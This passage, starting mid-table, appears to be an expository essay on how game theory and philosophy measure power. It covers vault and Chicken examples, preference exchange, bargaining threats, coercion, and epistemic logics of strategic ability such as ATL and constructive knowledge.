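| Condition on agent A | Order of the quantifiers | Who meets it for "the vault opens" | Who meets it for "the vault stays shut" |
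|---|---|---|---|
| Can force X | There is an a such that, for every b, o(a, b) is in X | Neither | Neither |
| Can answer for X | For every b, there is an a such that o(a, b) is in X | Both | Both |
| X is reachable | There is an a and there is a b such that o(a, b) is in X | Both | Both |
| X is an actual power | There is an a such that, for every b, o(a, b) is in X and, for every x in X, there is a b such that o(a, b) = x | Neither | Neither |

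## Whose preference prevails when two agents want opposite things

None of these conditions refers to what Ann and Ben want. Suppose Ann wants the vault open and Ben wants it shut. If both play well, Ben will get his way nine times in ten. Weber defined power as the probability of getting one's way despite resistance, so by that definition Ben has more power than Ann.

Resistance matters because when two agents want the same thing, the outcome doesn't show which of them has more power. Suppose two sisters share a car, both want to spend Sunday at the coast, and they go. We can't tell from the trip which of them has more say over the car, because they would have gone to the coast whether the older sister decided, the younger one decided, or they tossed a coin. If the older sister had wanted the mountains and they had still gone to the coast, we would have some evidence that the younger one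 has more say. Agreement can even result from power, as when an obedient player gives weight to the dominant player's payoffs, which is how *Power Relations in Game Theory* (De Luca, 2023) models obedience.

### Goldman's theory of power over an issue

The philosopher Alvin Goldman used conflict to compare people's power. In *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), he complained that writers on power had no comprehensive framework for stating their questions precisely. He wanted one that would help with questions such as how far a "power elite" dominates a country and how equality of power relates to justice.

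In Goldman's theory, power is always power over an issue, which is a question with more than one possible outcome, such as whether a law passes or a vault opens. A person can have a great deal of power over one issue and none over another.

In this theory, a person's power over an issue depends on what would happen if she wanted it to turn out one way and what would happen if she wanted the opposite. Only one of these is her actual wish. A farmer who wants rain and gets it has no power over the weather, because it would have rained even if he had wanted sun. To have power over the weather, he would need to get whichever he wanted.

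To compare two people's power over an issue, we suppose that they want opposite things. The one who would prevail has more power. The comparison works even if neither controls the issue completely, since one may usually, but not always, prevail over the other.

It matters what we hold fixed when we imagine someone wanting something else. The philosopher David Braybrooke objected that Goldman's analysis gives people powers too early. As Goldman reports in *Power, time, and cost* (1974), the analysis implies that Richard Nixon had the power in 1940 to nominate Warren Burger for Chief Justice in 1970, and that some twelve-year-old boy may already have the power to hit the first home run of the 1990 season. Braybrooke thought they might be able to acquire these powers but didn't have them yet.

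A game form deals with part of this problem by listing the strategies each agent has now. If Ann had wanted the vault open badly enough, she might have trained as a safecracker years ago. But when we ask what she could do in the vault game, we change only what she wants, and she still gets one attempt with ten digits. If she can train during the contest, we should include training among her strategies.

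### Success, luck and decisiveness

The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished luck, decisiveness and success in his 1980 essay *Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?* An agent's *luck* is the probability that she gets what she wants without trying. Her *decisiveness* is how much trying raises that probability. Her *success* is the sum of the two, which is the probability that she gets what she wants if she tries. Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss these terms in *Power and Luck*.

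Suppose 90 members of a committee of 100 want a proposal to pass, and a simple majority is enough. Each of the 90 is certain to get what she wants, but her success is entirely luck because she could not have changed the result alone.

*Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (Braham, 2004) defines power as the ability to force an outcome, freedom as being unprevented from doing or having something, and success as getting what one wants. Power implies freedom, but freedom doesn't imply power. A nephew may be free to inherit his aunt's house, since nobody is preventing it, but he can't make her leave it to him. Success doesn't imply power either. Braham's example is a slave whose preferences perfectly track his master's. The slave always gets what he wants, although he may be entirely powerless. His lack of power becomes clear if we imagine him wanting something his master doesn't.

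Braham also points out that it can be hard to tell whether someone has succeeded. A man who hands his wallet to a robber and lives has got what he wanted, given the choice between his money and his life, but he would have preferred to keep both. So we have to specify what each agent wants before we can tell who prevails. In the vault game, the agents care only about whether the vault opens.

Barry's measure also requires us to say what would happen if the agent didn't try. Suppose Ben wants the vault shut, and trying means rolling a die to set the code. If he doesn't try, the lock keeps its factory code. If everyone knows that code is 0, Ann will open the vault, so Ben's luck is 0 and his decisiveness is 0.9. If the factory gives each lock a random code, doing nothing protects Ben as well as rolling the die, so his luck is 0.9 and his decisiveness is 0. Yet once he rolls the die, he and Ann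 are in the same contest in both cases.

Dahl's measure had the same problem, since the master's power depended on whom the novice would have played otherwise. Barry's question helps us judge whether Ben's efforts were worthwhile. To compare Ben with Ann, we would do better with a measure that doesn't depend on what happens when somebody does nothing.

### Exchanging the preferences

We can get one by running the same contest twice and swapping the agents' preferences in between. In the vault game, for example, Ann still has to guess, and the rules require her to dial some digit.

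In the first contest, Ann wants the vault open and Ben wants it shut, and Ben prevails with probability 0.9. In the second, Ann wants it shut and Ben wants it open. If either of them rolls a die, the digit Ann dials still matches Ben's code only one time in ten, so Ann prevails with probability 0.9.

The vault stays shut with the same probability in both contests, but a different agent wants it shut in each. The rules favor the outcome "shut", so they favor whichever agent wants it. Ben's 0.9 in the first contest therefore does not show that he had more power than Ann.

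Now suppose Ann can see the code before she dials. If she wants the vault open, she dials the code, and if she wants it shut, she dials anything else. She is certain to prevail in both contests, so she has more power over whether the vault opens.

We can measure this by adding up each agent's guarantees for the two outcomes. When Ann has to guess the code, her guarantees are 0.1 for opening and 0.9 for staying shut, which add up to 1. Ben's guarantees are the same. When Ann can see the code, both of her guarantees are 1 and both of Ben's are 0, so her total is 2 and his is 0.

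Some cases fall in between. Suppose a hidden camera shows Ann the code half the time, and otherwise she has to guess. Or suppose there is no camera, but she may walk away without dialing.

| Version of the vault game | Ann: open | Ann: shut | Ann's total | Ben: open | Ben: shut | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has to guess | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ann has to guess but may walk away | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
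| A camera shows Ann the code half the time | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Ann always sees the code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the camera, neither agent can be certain of either outcome, so they would tie if we compared only what each can force. The totals show that Ann has more power, though less than she would have if the camera always worked. Walking away gives her a small advantage because it lets her keep the vault shut for certain, but it doesn't help her open it.

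### Why the four guarantees always total 2

The four guarantees add up to 2 in every row, and we can use the minimax theorem to show that they always will when both agents have finitely many strategies. Let X be a set of outcomes and not-X all the others. Write g_A(X) for A's guarantee of X, and similarly for B. If A wants X and B wants not-X, their preferences are fully opposed, so the theorem gives

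g_A(X) + g_B(not-X) = 1.

After the exchange, A wants not-X and B wants X, so

g_A(not-X) + g_B(X) = 1.

Adding the two equations gives

[g_A(X) + g_A(not-X)] + [g_B(X) + g_B(not-X)] = 2.

The first bracket is A's total and the second is B's. If A's total is above 1, B's is below 1 by the same amount, so we can always tell which agent has more power over a single issue, or whether their power is equal.

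Subtracting one equation from the other gives a less obvious result:

g_A(X) − g_B(X) = g_A(not-X) − g_B(not-X).

So if Ann is better than Ben at securing one outcome, she is better at securing the opposite outcome by the same margin. With the camera, her guarantee exceeds his by 0.5 for both "open" (0.55 against 0.05) and "shut" (0.95 against 0.45). We can therefore rank the agents on this issue without deciding which outcome is more important.

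An agent can have a winning strategy without having more power in this sense. In the game with four matches, where each player takes one or two and wants to take the last, the first player wins by taking one. Now suppose each player wants the other to take the last match. If the first player takes one, his opponent takes two, and if he takes two, his opponent takes one. Either way, he has to take the one match left. So whichever player wants the first player to take the last match can force that outcome, and the two players have equal power over who takes it.

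With five matches, the first player can force either result. If he wants to take the last match, he takes two and leaves three. If he wants his opponent to take it, he takes one and leaves four, which is the losing position we have just seen. He has more power over who takes the last match because he wins both contests.

The exchange is less natural for chess, because each player would be trying to get checkmated, and few people who ask whether one player is stronger than another mean that contest. Similarly, a bank may care only about keeping its vault shut, and then Ben's 0.9 is the number it needs. But that number measures how safe the vault is when Ben guards it, and doesn't show that he has more power than Ann.

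### When the rules favor what some people always want

It may seem misleading to say that a rule favors an outcome, rather than particular people, when the same people always want that outcome. Suppose a constitution requires a large majority for any change to property law. This favors the existing law over any alternative, whoever supports it. In practice, landowners may always support the existing law and their tenants always oppose it. In Barry's terms, the landowners are often lucky, since they get what they want without doing anything.

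Lukes and Haglund object to describing such cases as luck. On the view they criticize, people favored by social structures have the good luck to get what they want without trying, while others have the bad luck to face collective action problems that stop them from furthering their interests. Lukes and Haglund argue that calling this luck explains nothing and takes the politics out of the subject. They also think it goes with a narrow conception of power, in which power must be intentional, further the wants of the powerful and work through positive interventions that alter other people's incentives.

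Their objection is a good reason to look beyond the exchange. If the landowners' grandparents wrote the constitution, they used power to give their side an advantage, which partly explains why the landowners keep winning. But we can represent the writing of the constitution as an earlier game over what the rules would be. Even if the grandparents had much more power than the tenants in that game, the rules they wrote can still give landowners and tenants equal power over whether the law changes. If the tenants came to like the law and the landowners to dislike it, the rules would protect the tenants instead.

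### Power over several issues

An agent may prevail on some issues and lose on others. When Alice chooses the place and Bob chooses the day, Alice has a total of 2 and Bob has 0 on whether they go to the cinema. On whether they go on Saturday, Bob has 2 and Alice has 0. To say which of them has more power in general, we need to decide how much weight to give each issue.

Giving every issue the same weight doesn't solve this, because the totals depend on how we count the issues. If there are three places and two days, we could ask separately whether they go to the cinema, the museum and the park. That gives Alice three issues and Bob only one, so her total is 6 and his is 2. Adding a fourth place would raise her total again, although Bob's control over the day wouldn't change.

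We should accept this objection and claim less. Dahl thought we could rank United States senators by their power over foreign policy and, separately, by their power over tax and fiscal policy. Such rankings are useful even if nobody can combine them into one.

Sometimes we can also rank two agents across all the issues without using weights. In the original afternoon game, Alice either books the cinema or lets Bob pick the museum or the park. She has a total of 2 on whether they go to the cinema, since she can force either answer. On whether they go to the museum, each can force "no" and neither can force "yes", so they both have 1. The same is true of the park. Alice has at least as much power as Bob on every question and more on one, so she ranks higher however we weight them. If each agent has more power than the other on some issue, any overall ranking depends on weights, and people who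 disagree about what is important will reasonably disagree about the ranking.

### Does power depend on preferences at all?

Researchers disagree about whether preferences should have any role in measuring power. The dispute began with voting, where a *power index* gives each voter a number based on how often her vote could change the result. Braham and the economist Manfred Holler describe an example from Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén in which a federal government needs the approval of one of two provinces to pass a law. The government belongs to four possible coalitions, counting itself alone, and three of them would change from winning to losing if it left. Each province also belongs to four coalitions, but only one of them wins with the province and would lose without it. The Banzhaf index, a common power index, therefore gives the government 3/4 and each province 1/4.

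Napel and Widgrén think this gives the provinces too much power. Suppose the government offers one province almost nothing in return for its support. The province could refuse, but if it cares about its share it will accept, because the government could otherwise turn to the other province and leave it with nothing. On this view, a measure of power should take account of preferences and ignore choices that nobody would rationally make.

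Braham and Holler reply that a measure of an agent's power must not refer to that agent's own preferences. They call this their "core theorem", although they say it isn't a formal theorem. They conclude that power lies in the game form and not in how anyone plays the game. They give three reasons.

Not wanting to do something is different from being unable to do it. In one example, Robinson Crusoe has a laptop on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He dislikes Wagner and always reads the book, but he could still watch the opera.

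Someone might answer that an agent must at least be able to *want* to do a thing. Robinson might be so terrified of Wagner that he could never choose the opera. Braham and Holler say that the opera is then not one of his strategies, so we should remove it from the game form. This Robinson has less power than one who merely finds Wagner boring, but only because they have different strategies.

Their remaining reason is that power is a capacity, which can exist without being used. Salt is soluble even if it never gets wet. The United States Congress has the power to override a presidential veto with a two-thirds majority, even if the president never vetoes anything.

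These arguments show that it is wrong to treat the provinces as unable to refuse, but not that the provinces will get a good deal. Braham and Holler accept that we need to know agents' preferences to predict what they will do with their power and how much it is worth to them. They also think that whether a province can get a better offer depends on what it and the government know. If it isn't clear whether the other province has already refused, the one that receives the offer may be able to hold out for more. They count this information as part of the game form.

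The exchange of preferences satisfies Braham and Holler's condition, even though it involves preferences, because we can calculate the four guarantees without knowing what Ann and Ben actually want. We only suppose that they want opposite things, first one way round and then the other, and work out from the game form what each could secure. The government can stop the law from passing, and so can the two provinces acting together, but neither side can pass it alone. The two sides therefore have equal power over whether it passes, whatever they think of it, and the rules favor the existing law.

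Braham and Holler's own example raises a difficulty for the claim that power lies in the game form alone. They include Robinson's knowledge of how to operate the computer among the facts that make him able to watch the opera. A chess master and a novice have the same legal moves, but the master knows much more about how to use them. If an agent's abilities include know-how, we can't fully determine the players' power from the rules of chess.

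### Changing only one agent's preferences

*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) takes a position between the two sides. An agent's *menu* is the set of outcomes she can bring about as her own preferences vary and the other agents' preferences stay fixed. In a vote between Yes and No, her menu contains both outcomes if her vote decides the result, and only one if the other votes have already settled it.

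One framework covers procedures in which agents report their preferences and nobody can do better by lying. In it, an agent's "freedom" is her influence over the parts of the outcome that matter to her, and her "power over others" is her influence over the parts that matter to them. When students choose rooms in turn, for instance, a student's freedom is the set of rooms she could get, and she has power over a later student if her choice affects which room he gets.

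They also prove a result relating success to choice. An agent can do well by luck in a particular case, as when everyone in a vote happens to agree. But suppose that each outcome that matters to her could be her favorite. Then one procedure leaves her at least as well off as another for every combination of preferences if and only if, whatever the other agents want, its menu contains everything in the other procedure's menu.

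The idea of a menu applies to the vault when Ann sees the code. Suppose Ben wants the vault shut. It will still open if Ann wants it open, and stay shut if she doesn't, so her menu contains both outcomes. Ben's menu contains only the outcome that Ann wants, which agrees with the exchange. When Ann has to guess the code, the framework doesn't apply, because no digit is best for her against every code.

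Basteck and Lojkine describe a power index by Görlach and Motz (2024) that is closer to the exchange. It measures how the result would change if an agent had the preferences of one of the other players. Basteck and Lojkine think this makes sense in some situations but less in others, and they point out that it can't measure power when there is only one agent. That is no drawback for comparing two opponents. The index depends on the strength of the agent's preferences as well as their order.

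But the effect depends on whether we change one agent's preference or both. Suppose Ann has to guess the code and Ben comes to want the vault open, as she does. Their chance of opening it now depends on how well they coordinate. The vault will open if both think of 7 as the obvious digit, but only one time in ten if they choose at random. So changing Ben's preference alone could have a large effect or none. If we change Ann's preference at the same time, they are still opponents, and what each can secure doesn't depend on whether they think alike. Ann, who now wants the vault shut, can secure that with probability 0.9, and Ben can secure its opening with probability 0.1.

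## When interests are only partly opposed

In the vault game, whatever is bad for Ann is good for Ben. If both play well, Ann gets only what she can guarantee herself, because Ben does best by holding her to it. In most conflicts outside games, interests are only partly opposed. A union and an employer disagree about wages, but a strike hurts both, so the employer may not want to do what would hurt the union most.

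### A game of Chicken

Suppose Cora and Dan are driving towards each other on a road wide enough for one car. Each can swerve or drive straight. Each most wants to drive straight while the other swerves, and both dread a crash. Game theorists call this Chicken. The table lists Cora's payoff first.

| | Dan swerves | Dan drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Cora swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Cora drives straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

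Cora can guarantee herself 2 by swerving, but this doesn't determine what she will get. If she drives straight, Dan can hold her to 0 by driving straight too, but then he also gets 0, when he could have had 2 by swerving. If he is sure that she won't swerve, he will swerve, and she will get 4. The same is true of Dan, and they can't both get 4.

Neither driver can force the outcome they like best, since the other can always drive straight. A pair of strategies is called an equilibrium if neither driver would do better by changing strategy alone. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver goes straight with probability 1/3, so they crash one time in nine, and each expects a payoff of about 2.67. The rules are the same for both drivers, and we can't tell from them which equilibrium to expect.

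### Giving up the option to swerve

Now suppose Dan locks his steering wheel so that he can only drive straight, and Cora sees him do it. She gets 2 if she swerves and 0 if she drives straight, so she swerves, and Dan gets 4.

The economist Schelling (1980) argues that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The trick can fail if the seller finds the third person and pays him a modest sum to cancel the bet.

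Commitment also fails if the other side doesn't learn of it in time. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where signing a letter makes its offer final. If both sign before either letter arrives, no sale is possible. If Cora and Dan lock their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

When preferences are fully opposed, giving up strategies never helps, because having fewer to choose from can't raise an agent's guarantee. In Chicken, giving up a strategy lowers Dan's guarantee from 2 to 0, because Cora could now crash into him, but he gets 4 because she doesn't want to crash.

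So having fewer strategies can bring more success, but it is doubtful that Dan has more power. Before he locked the wheel, either driver could prevent Dan from getting through ahead of Cora, and neither could ensure it, so they had equal power over that issue. Afterwards, Cora alone decides whether he gets through or they crash. If we exchanged their preferences, so that Dan wanted the crash and Cora didn't care about her own safety but wanted him to get through, she would still get the result she wanted. The index in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Görlach and Motz, 2024) is also higher for Cora, because once Dan has locked the wheel, the result depends only on what she wants.

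A driver whose steering breaks by accident also gets through if Cora notices in time, but we would call him lucky rather than powerful. Dan, unlike him, had a choice. The power therefore seems to lie in being able to bind oneself, not in being bound. Even this ability doesn't increase what Dan can force, because Cora can still drive into a car with a locked wheel. It helps him only because she would rather swerve than crash, so we can't measure it from the game form alone.

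### What it costs to refuse

Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that a measure of power has to include costs as well as changes in behavior. An uncle's offer of $1,000 might raise the chance that Dahl's student reads the book by as much as the teacher's threat to fail him. Dahl's measure would then give the uncle and the teacher equal power, although the uncle has to pay the student and the teacher only has to make a threat.

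Harsanyi calls what A gives up to acquire or use power over B the *cost* of A's power. The *strength* of A's power is what B would lose by not complying. For the student, that loss is the result of failing the course. Whether B complies depends on how unpleasant compliance is as well as on the strength of A's power. The student will read the book if that is less unpleasant than failing, but he may refuse if the teacher demands ten books, even though the strength of the teacher's power is the same.

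In *Intraorganizational Influence Relations and the Optimality of Collective Action* (Zusman and Rausser, 1992), the strength of power depends on how much the person seeking influence spends. If a water user spends c on influencing the official who regulates water use, the strength is α(c) for a reward and −β(c) for a penalty, measured by its value to the official. The user could, for instance, contribute to the official's political support or support an opponent. The official can also affect the user's welfare by changing how much water the user may take.

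When both sides can put pressure on each other like this, refusing leaves both worse off, so Harsanyi uses a different measure based on bargaining theory.

### Threats in a bargain

Suppose Nora produces milk and Omar makes cheese. Together they can earn $100 a day, which they have to divide. If they fail to agree, Nora can earn $30 a day by selling to someone else, and Omar can earn $10 by using other milk. These two amounts are called their *threat point*.

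In John Nash's theory of bargaining, the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over the threat point. If S is the total to be divided, x is Nora's share, and d_N and d_O are the amounts she and Omar get without an agreement, the division maximizes

(x − d_N)(S − x − d_O),

which gives

x = (S + d_N − d_O)/2.

So Nora gets $60 and Omar gets $40, and each is $30 better off than without an agreement.

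Harsanyi showed that an older theory by Frederik Zeuthen leads to the same division, as Bishop (1964) reports in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*. Zeuthen's theory explains who makes the next concession. Suppose Nora demands $75 and Omar offers $55. Nora's demand would give her $45 more than her other buyer pays, and accepting Omar's offer would cost her $20 of that, or 44 percent. Omar's offer would leave him $35 better off than no agreement, and accepting Nora's demand would cost him $20 of that, or 57 percent. Nora makes the next concession because she would give up a smaller share of her gain than Omar would of his.

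The product of the two gains is also smaller under her demand (45 × 15 = 675) than under his offer (25 × 35 = 875). The party who has to concede is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product, so the concessions lead towards the division with the largest product.

Rausser and Swinnen point out that Nash's original problem takes the threat point as given. But each side may be able to change it. Suppose Omar can block the lane that Nora's trucks use, which would reduce what she earns without an agreement from $30 to $10 and what he earns from $10 to $5. If he threatens to do this unless they agree, Nora's share falls to (100 + 10 − 5)/2 = $52.50. Omar gains $7.50 without blocking the lane. If blocking it would leave him with a loss of $15, her share would rise to $62.50, and he would do better not to make the threat. A threat improves his share only if carrying it out would hurt her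 more than him.

Nora's share depends on d_N − d_O, so when they choose their threats, she wants this difference as large as possible and he wants it as small as possible. Their interests are fully opposed in that choice, so the minimax theorem applies to it even though they both want an agreement. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman describe a more general measure, the value of a game, as an evaluation of each player's position that accounts for the threats players can make against one another.

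These calculations assume that people would carry out their threats. Omar would lose money by blocking the lane after the talks had failed, so Nora may not believe him. This assumption also matters a lot in Chicken. Suppose each point is worth $100 and the drivers can pay each other. With Dan's wheel locked, Cora can threaten to drive straight unless he pays her. If he believes her, the threat point is a crash, in which both get nothing, and they split the $600 available equally. Dan then gets through but pays Cora $100. Locking the wheel benefits him fully only if she can't commit herself too, or if they have no way to make a deal. Schelling remarks that drivers who meet on a narrow road have no custom of bidding for the right of way.

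Attitudes to risk also affect how the surplus is split. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) presents a model in which both sides choose how tough to be, and greater toughness makes the talks more likely to break down. Equally placed bargainers split the surplus equally, but if one is more risk-averse, that one gets less. If Nora has a loan to repay and needs the talks to succeed, Omar may get more than $40 even without a better alternative.

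In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) measures A's power over B by B's dependence on A. The more B wants something that A controls, and the harder it is for B to get it elsewhere, the more B depends on A. For example, if Nora's other buyer offered more, so that she could earn $50 without Omar, her share would rise to $70.

Emerson also argues that equal power doesn't cancel out. If neither Nora nor Omar could earn anything alone, they would get $50 each, and either could cost the other the full $50 by walking away. If each could earn $45 alone, they would still get $50 each, but walking away would cost the other only $5. They are evenly matched in both cases, but they have much more power over each other in the first. Two agents with fully opposed preferences can't both gain power over an issue, because their totals always add up to 2.

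### Changing the game and imposing sanctions

Two other definitions include more detail than Dahl's about how A changes what B does. In *On the Concept of Power in Economics*, the economist Pranab Bardhan (1991) discusses bargaining as one area where people exercise power. He suggests, in a definition that De Luca quotes, that A has power over B if A can change B's equilibrium outcome by altering the preferences, strategies or information in the game. Dan does this to Cora by removing one of his own strategies, and the resulting change in her behavior also fits Dahl's definition.

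But Dan would also meet Bardhan's condition if he jammed his wheel so that he could only swerve. Cora would then drive straight, and he would have changed her outcome in her favor. De Luca objects that definitions like Dahl's and Bardhan's don't specify the direction of the change. Samuel Bowles's definition does, since the one-sided sanctions it describes must work in A's favor.

This asymmetry makes Bowles's definition useful for saying who is dominant, but often the definition doesn't settle the question. If both drivers can lock their wheels, neither meets the condition, although the first to do so will get through. Bowles gives only a sufficient condition, so one of them may still have power.

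A's gain doesn't have to be B's loss. Bowles and Gintis (2007) argue in *Power* that when contracts are incomplete, people may use power in ways that benefit some and harm nobody, or in ways that disadvantage those without it. An employer might threaten to dismiss workers for carelessness, which could prevent accidents that would have hurt everyone in the factory, or for refusing to work through their lunch break.

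Sanctions need not come from the person who benefits from them. In Basu (1986), in *One Kind of Power*, a king takes part of what each of his subjects owns. A subject is disloyal if he refuses to pay, and also if he trades with anyone disloyal. Let g be what a subject would gain by refusing, k the king's punishment, and d the cost of losing his trading partners. If everyone expects everyone else to stay loyal, refusing isn't worthwhile as long as

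g < k + d.

This can hold even if k is 0. The subjects would all be better off if they all stopped handing over goods at once, but each continues because he fears what the others would do to him. Basu adds that there need not be a king, since the same beliefs could sustain a ritual in which everyone throws the goods away. It would then be hard to name anyone who has power over the rest, although nobody dares to stop.

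In another of Basu's models, a laborer accepts a deal with a landlord that leaves him worse off than if he had no dealings with the landlord. This can happen if refusing would also damage his relations with other people. A deal can therefore look voluntary, and be better for the laborer than refusing, and still be coerced. To recognize the coercion, we have to compare the deal with what he would have had if the landlord had left him alone, not only with what he would have if he refused.

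### Power that prevents a conflict

Basu's subjects know they would rather keep their goods. Lukes objects that power may be greatest when it stops people from having such wishes. If A can shape what B wants, B may do as A likes without any threat, and nobody will see a conflict.

Suppose a factory's smoke makes people in a town ill, and the owner persuades them that it is harmless. They stop wanting a filter, and the town council never votes on one. The owner has done better than if he had fought a vote and won it, but we would miss his power if we looked for it only in open disputes.

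The exchange of preferences also misses this kind of power, even though it imagines a dispute and so doesn't need an open one. We would suppose that the residents want a filter and the owner doesn't, and work out who would prevail. The residents might easily win the vote. But supposing that they want a filter removes the effect of the owner's persuasion, which is what kept them from asking for one.

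One reply is to compare what happens with what would have happened if the owner had not changed the residents' preferences. If they would have wanted a filter and would have got one without his persuasion, then it changed the result in his favor. We can represent this as a longer game in which he first chooses whether to run a publicity campaign and the town then decides about the filter. This also fits Bardhan's definition, which counts changing someone's preferences as a way of altering the game.

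It is hard to say what the residents would otherwise have wanted. We could imagine the town without the campaign, but some people might have put up with the smoke anyway because they needed the jobs. Others may still want a filter but be afraid to say so, in which case the owner has silenced them without changing their preferences. If we imagine the town without the factory, there is no smoke to have an opinion about. People also get their preferences from parents, teachers and newspapers, and if we removed all of these influences, they would have no preferences left.

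We therefore have to choose which influences to remove. If a doctor convinces the residents that the smoke is dangerous, she changes what they want just as the owner did, but most people would remove his influence and keep hers because she told the truth. Lukes thinks that every conception of power depends on a moral and political viewpoint, even those presented as purely analytical. That seems right about choosing which influences to remove, at least in cases like this one. But two people who disagree about whether the owner misled the town can still agree on what the council would have done if the residents had wanted a filter.

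## Having a winning strategy without being able to identify it

The factory owner gets his way because the residents don't know what the smoke does to them, so they never ask for a filter. People who know what they want can also fail because of what they don't know. Ann wants the vault open, and she fails nine times in ten only because she doesn't know Ben's code.

### The robber and the safe

In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes (2007) discuss a riskier version of the vault game. A banker sets the code of a safe and changes it from time to time. A robber, who doesn't know the code, can enter the vault and type a number. The right number opens the safe, and a wrong one shuts the vault door and traps him inside.

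The robber has a plan that would work for every code. If the code is 00000, he types 00000, if it is 00001, he types 00001, and so on. But he can't carry it out, because the safe looks the same to him whatever the code is. The plan isn't a uniform strategy, because a uniform strategy σ must satisfy σ(s) = σ(t) whenever the agent can't distinguish situation s from situation t.

Uniformity alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the banker sets the code to 23087 and goes to lunch for an hour. The strategy "type 23087, whatever the situation" is uniform and opens the safe, so the robber now has a uniform winning strategy. He knows that he has one, because some number must be right and nobody will change it during that hour. But he doesn't know which number it is, so he can open the safe only by luck.

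### Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one it is

A detective may know that one of the guests stole a necklace without knowing which guest did it. Philosophers call this knowledge *de dicto*. If she knows of a particular guest that he stole it, her knowledge is *de re*. The robber knows de dicto that he has a winning strategy. To open the safe reliably, he would need de re knowledge of a particular strategy that it wins.

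We can write the difference with quantifiers. Let S be the set of situations the agent can't tell apart from the actual one, including the actual one. A strategy wins in a situation s if it succeeds from s whatever the other agents do.

- The agent knows de dicto that it can win if, for every s in S, there is a uniform strategy σ that wins in s.
- The agent knows de re how to win if there is a uniform strategy σ such that, for every s in S, σ wins in s.

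Forcing and answering differ by the same change of order. In the vault game, it is the same difference at two moments. Before Ben sets the code, Ann has an answer to each of his strategies. Afterwards, the code is fixed and she knows de dicto that some digit opens the lock, but her chances of opening it are no better than before.

Belardinelli (2015), in *A Logic of Knowledge and Strategies with Imperfect Information*, analyzes this game with only two codes. Bob secretly picks 0 or 1, and Anne wins if she picks the same number. Once Bob has chosen, Anne knows that some strategy will win, but there is no strategy that she knows will win. In Belardinelli's logic, these two statements contain the same operators in a different order.

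An agent can therefore acquire a uniform winning strategy just by waiting. Before Bob chooses, neither "pick 0" nor "pick 1" is certain to win, so Anne has no winning strategy. Once he has chosen, one of them is certain to win, so she has one. Jamroga and Ågotnes remark that their robber can also wait a moment and will "magically get one".

This breaks the method of working backwards that solved the game with the matches. That method relies on the rule that a player who can get to a winning position is already in one. Whichever number Bob picks, Anne then has a winning strategy, so the rule implies that she also has one at the start, but she doesn't. *Comparing variants of strategic ability* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2013) lists rules of this kind among the properties of games that people usually take for granted and that may fail under different assumptions about the players. Belardinelli partly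 restores the rule for agents who remember everything they have seen, by requiring more at the later position. Anne must have a strategy there that she *knows* will win. She doesn't, so the rule no longer implies that she has a winning strategy at the start.

Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability. Each level implies the ones below it in this table.

| Level of ability | An example with the robber |
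|---|---|
| He has a uniform winning strategy and knows which one it is | He has watched the banker type the code |
| He knows only that he has a uniform winning strategy | The banker has set a code and gone to lunch |
| He has a uniform winning strategy but may not know it | Some number would open the safe, but he suspects that the banker has disabled the keypad |
| He may happen to do what wins, though no uniform strategy is certain to | The banker has yet to choose a code, and the robber won't see it |

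They think all four are useful and that the top one is particularly important and natural. It is the only one under which the robber knows what to type.

### How logicians corrected the early logics

Computer scientists ran into this problem when they tried to describe what the parts of a computer system can achieve. In 1997, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL). Its basic formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, means that the group A has a joint strategy that ensures φ whatever everyone else does. This is the strong definition of power applied to events that unfold over time. ATL assumes that every agent always knows the complete state of the system.

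Van der Hoek and Wooldridge later added knowledge operators to ATL, creating a logic called ATEL. But they kept ATL's definition of a strategy, which lets an agent choose different actions in states it can't tell apart. So even before the banker picks a code, it is true in ATEL that the robber can open the safe, because the perfect plan counts as a strategy even though he can't carry it out. It is also true that he *knows* he can open it, because he has this plan in every state he considers possible.

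An early correction allowed only uniform strategies. This removed the perfect plan, but logicians still couldn't express that the robber knows how to open the safe. The formula "the robber knows that he has a winning strategy" is true if he has one in each state he considers possible, even if the strategy differs from state to state. *Representing Strategies* (2016) also finds that uniform strategies in general don't meet the expectation that an agent can identify the strategy as well as execute it. A logic called ATOL, which Jamroga had helped to design, solved this problem by adding a separate operator for each way someone might identify the strategy. He and Ågotnes came to find these operators "rather baroque".

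Their own solution is to evaluate a formula in a set of states at once. If Q is a set of states, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ is true in Q when agent a has a single uniform strategy that ensures φ from every state in Q. The agent *constructively knows* that it can ensure φ if ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ is true in the set of states it can't tell apart from the actual one. The name comes from constructivism, a tradition in mathematics which holds that one must find an object to prove that it exists. For the robber at lunchtime, this set contains 100,000 states, one for each five-digit code, and no code opens the safe in more than one of them. So he knows that he has a winning strategy, but he doesn't constructively know it.

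We can also use this operator to describe what one agent knows about another's ability. An accomplice may know that the banker knows how to open the safe, even if the accomplice can't name the right number. If he can name the number that the banker knows to be right, he has a different and more useful kind of knowledge.

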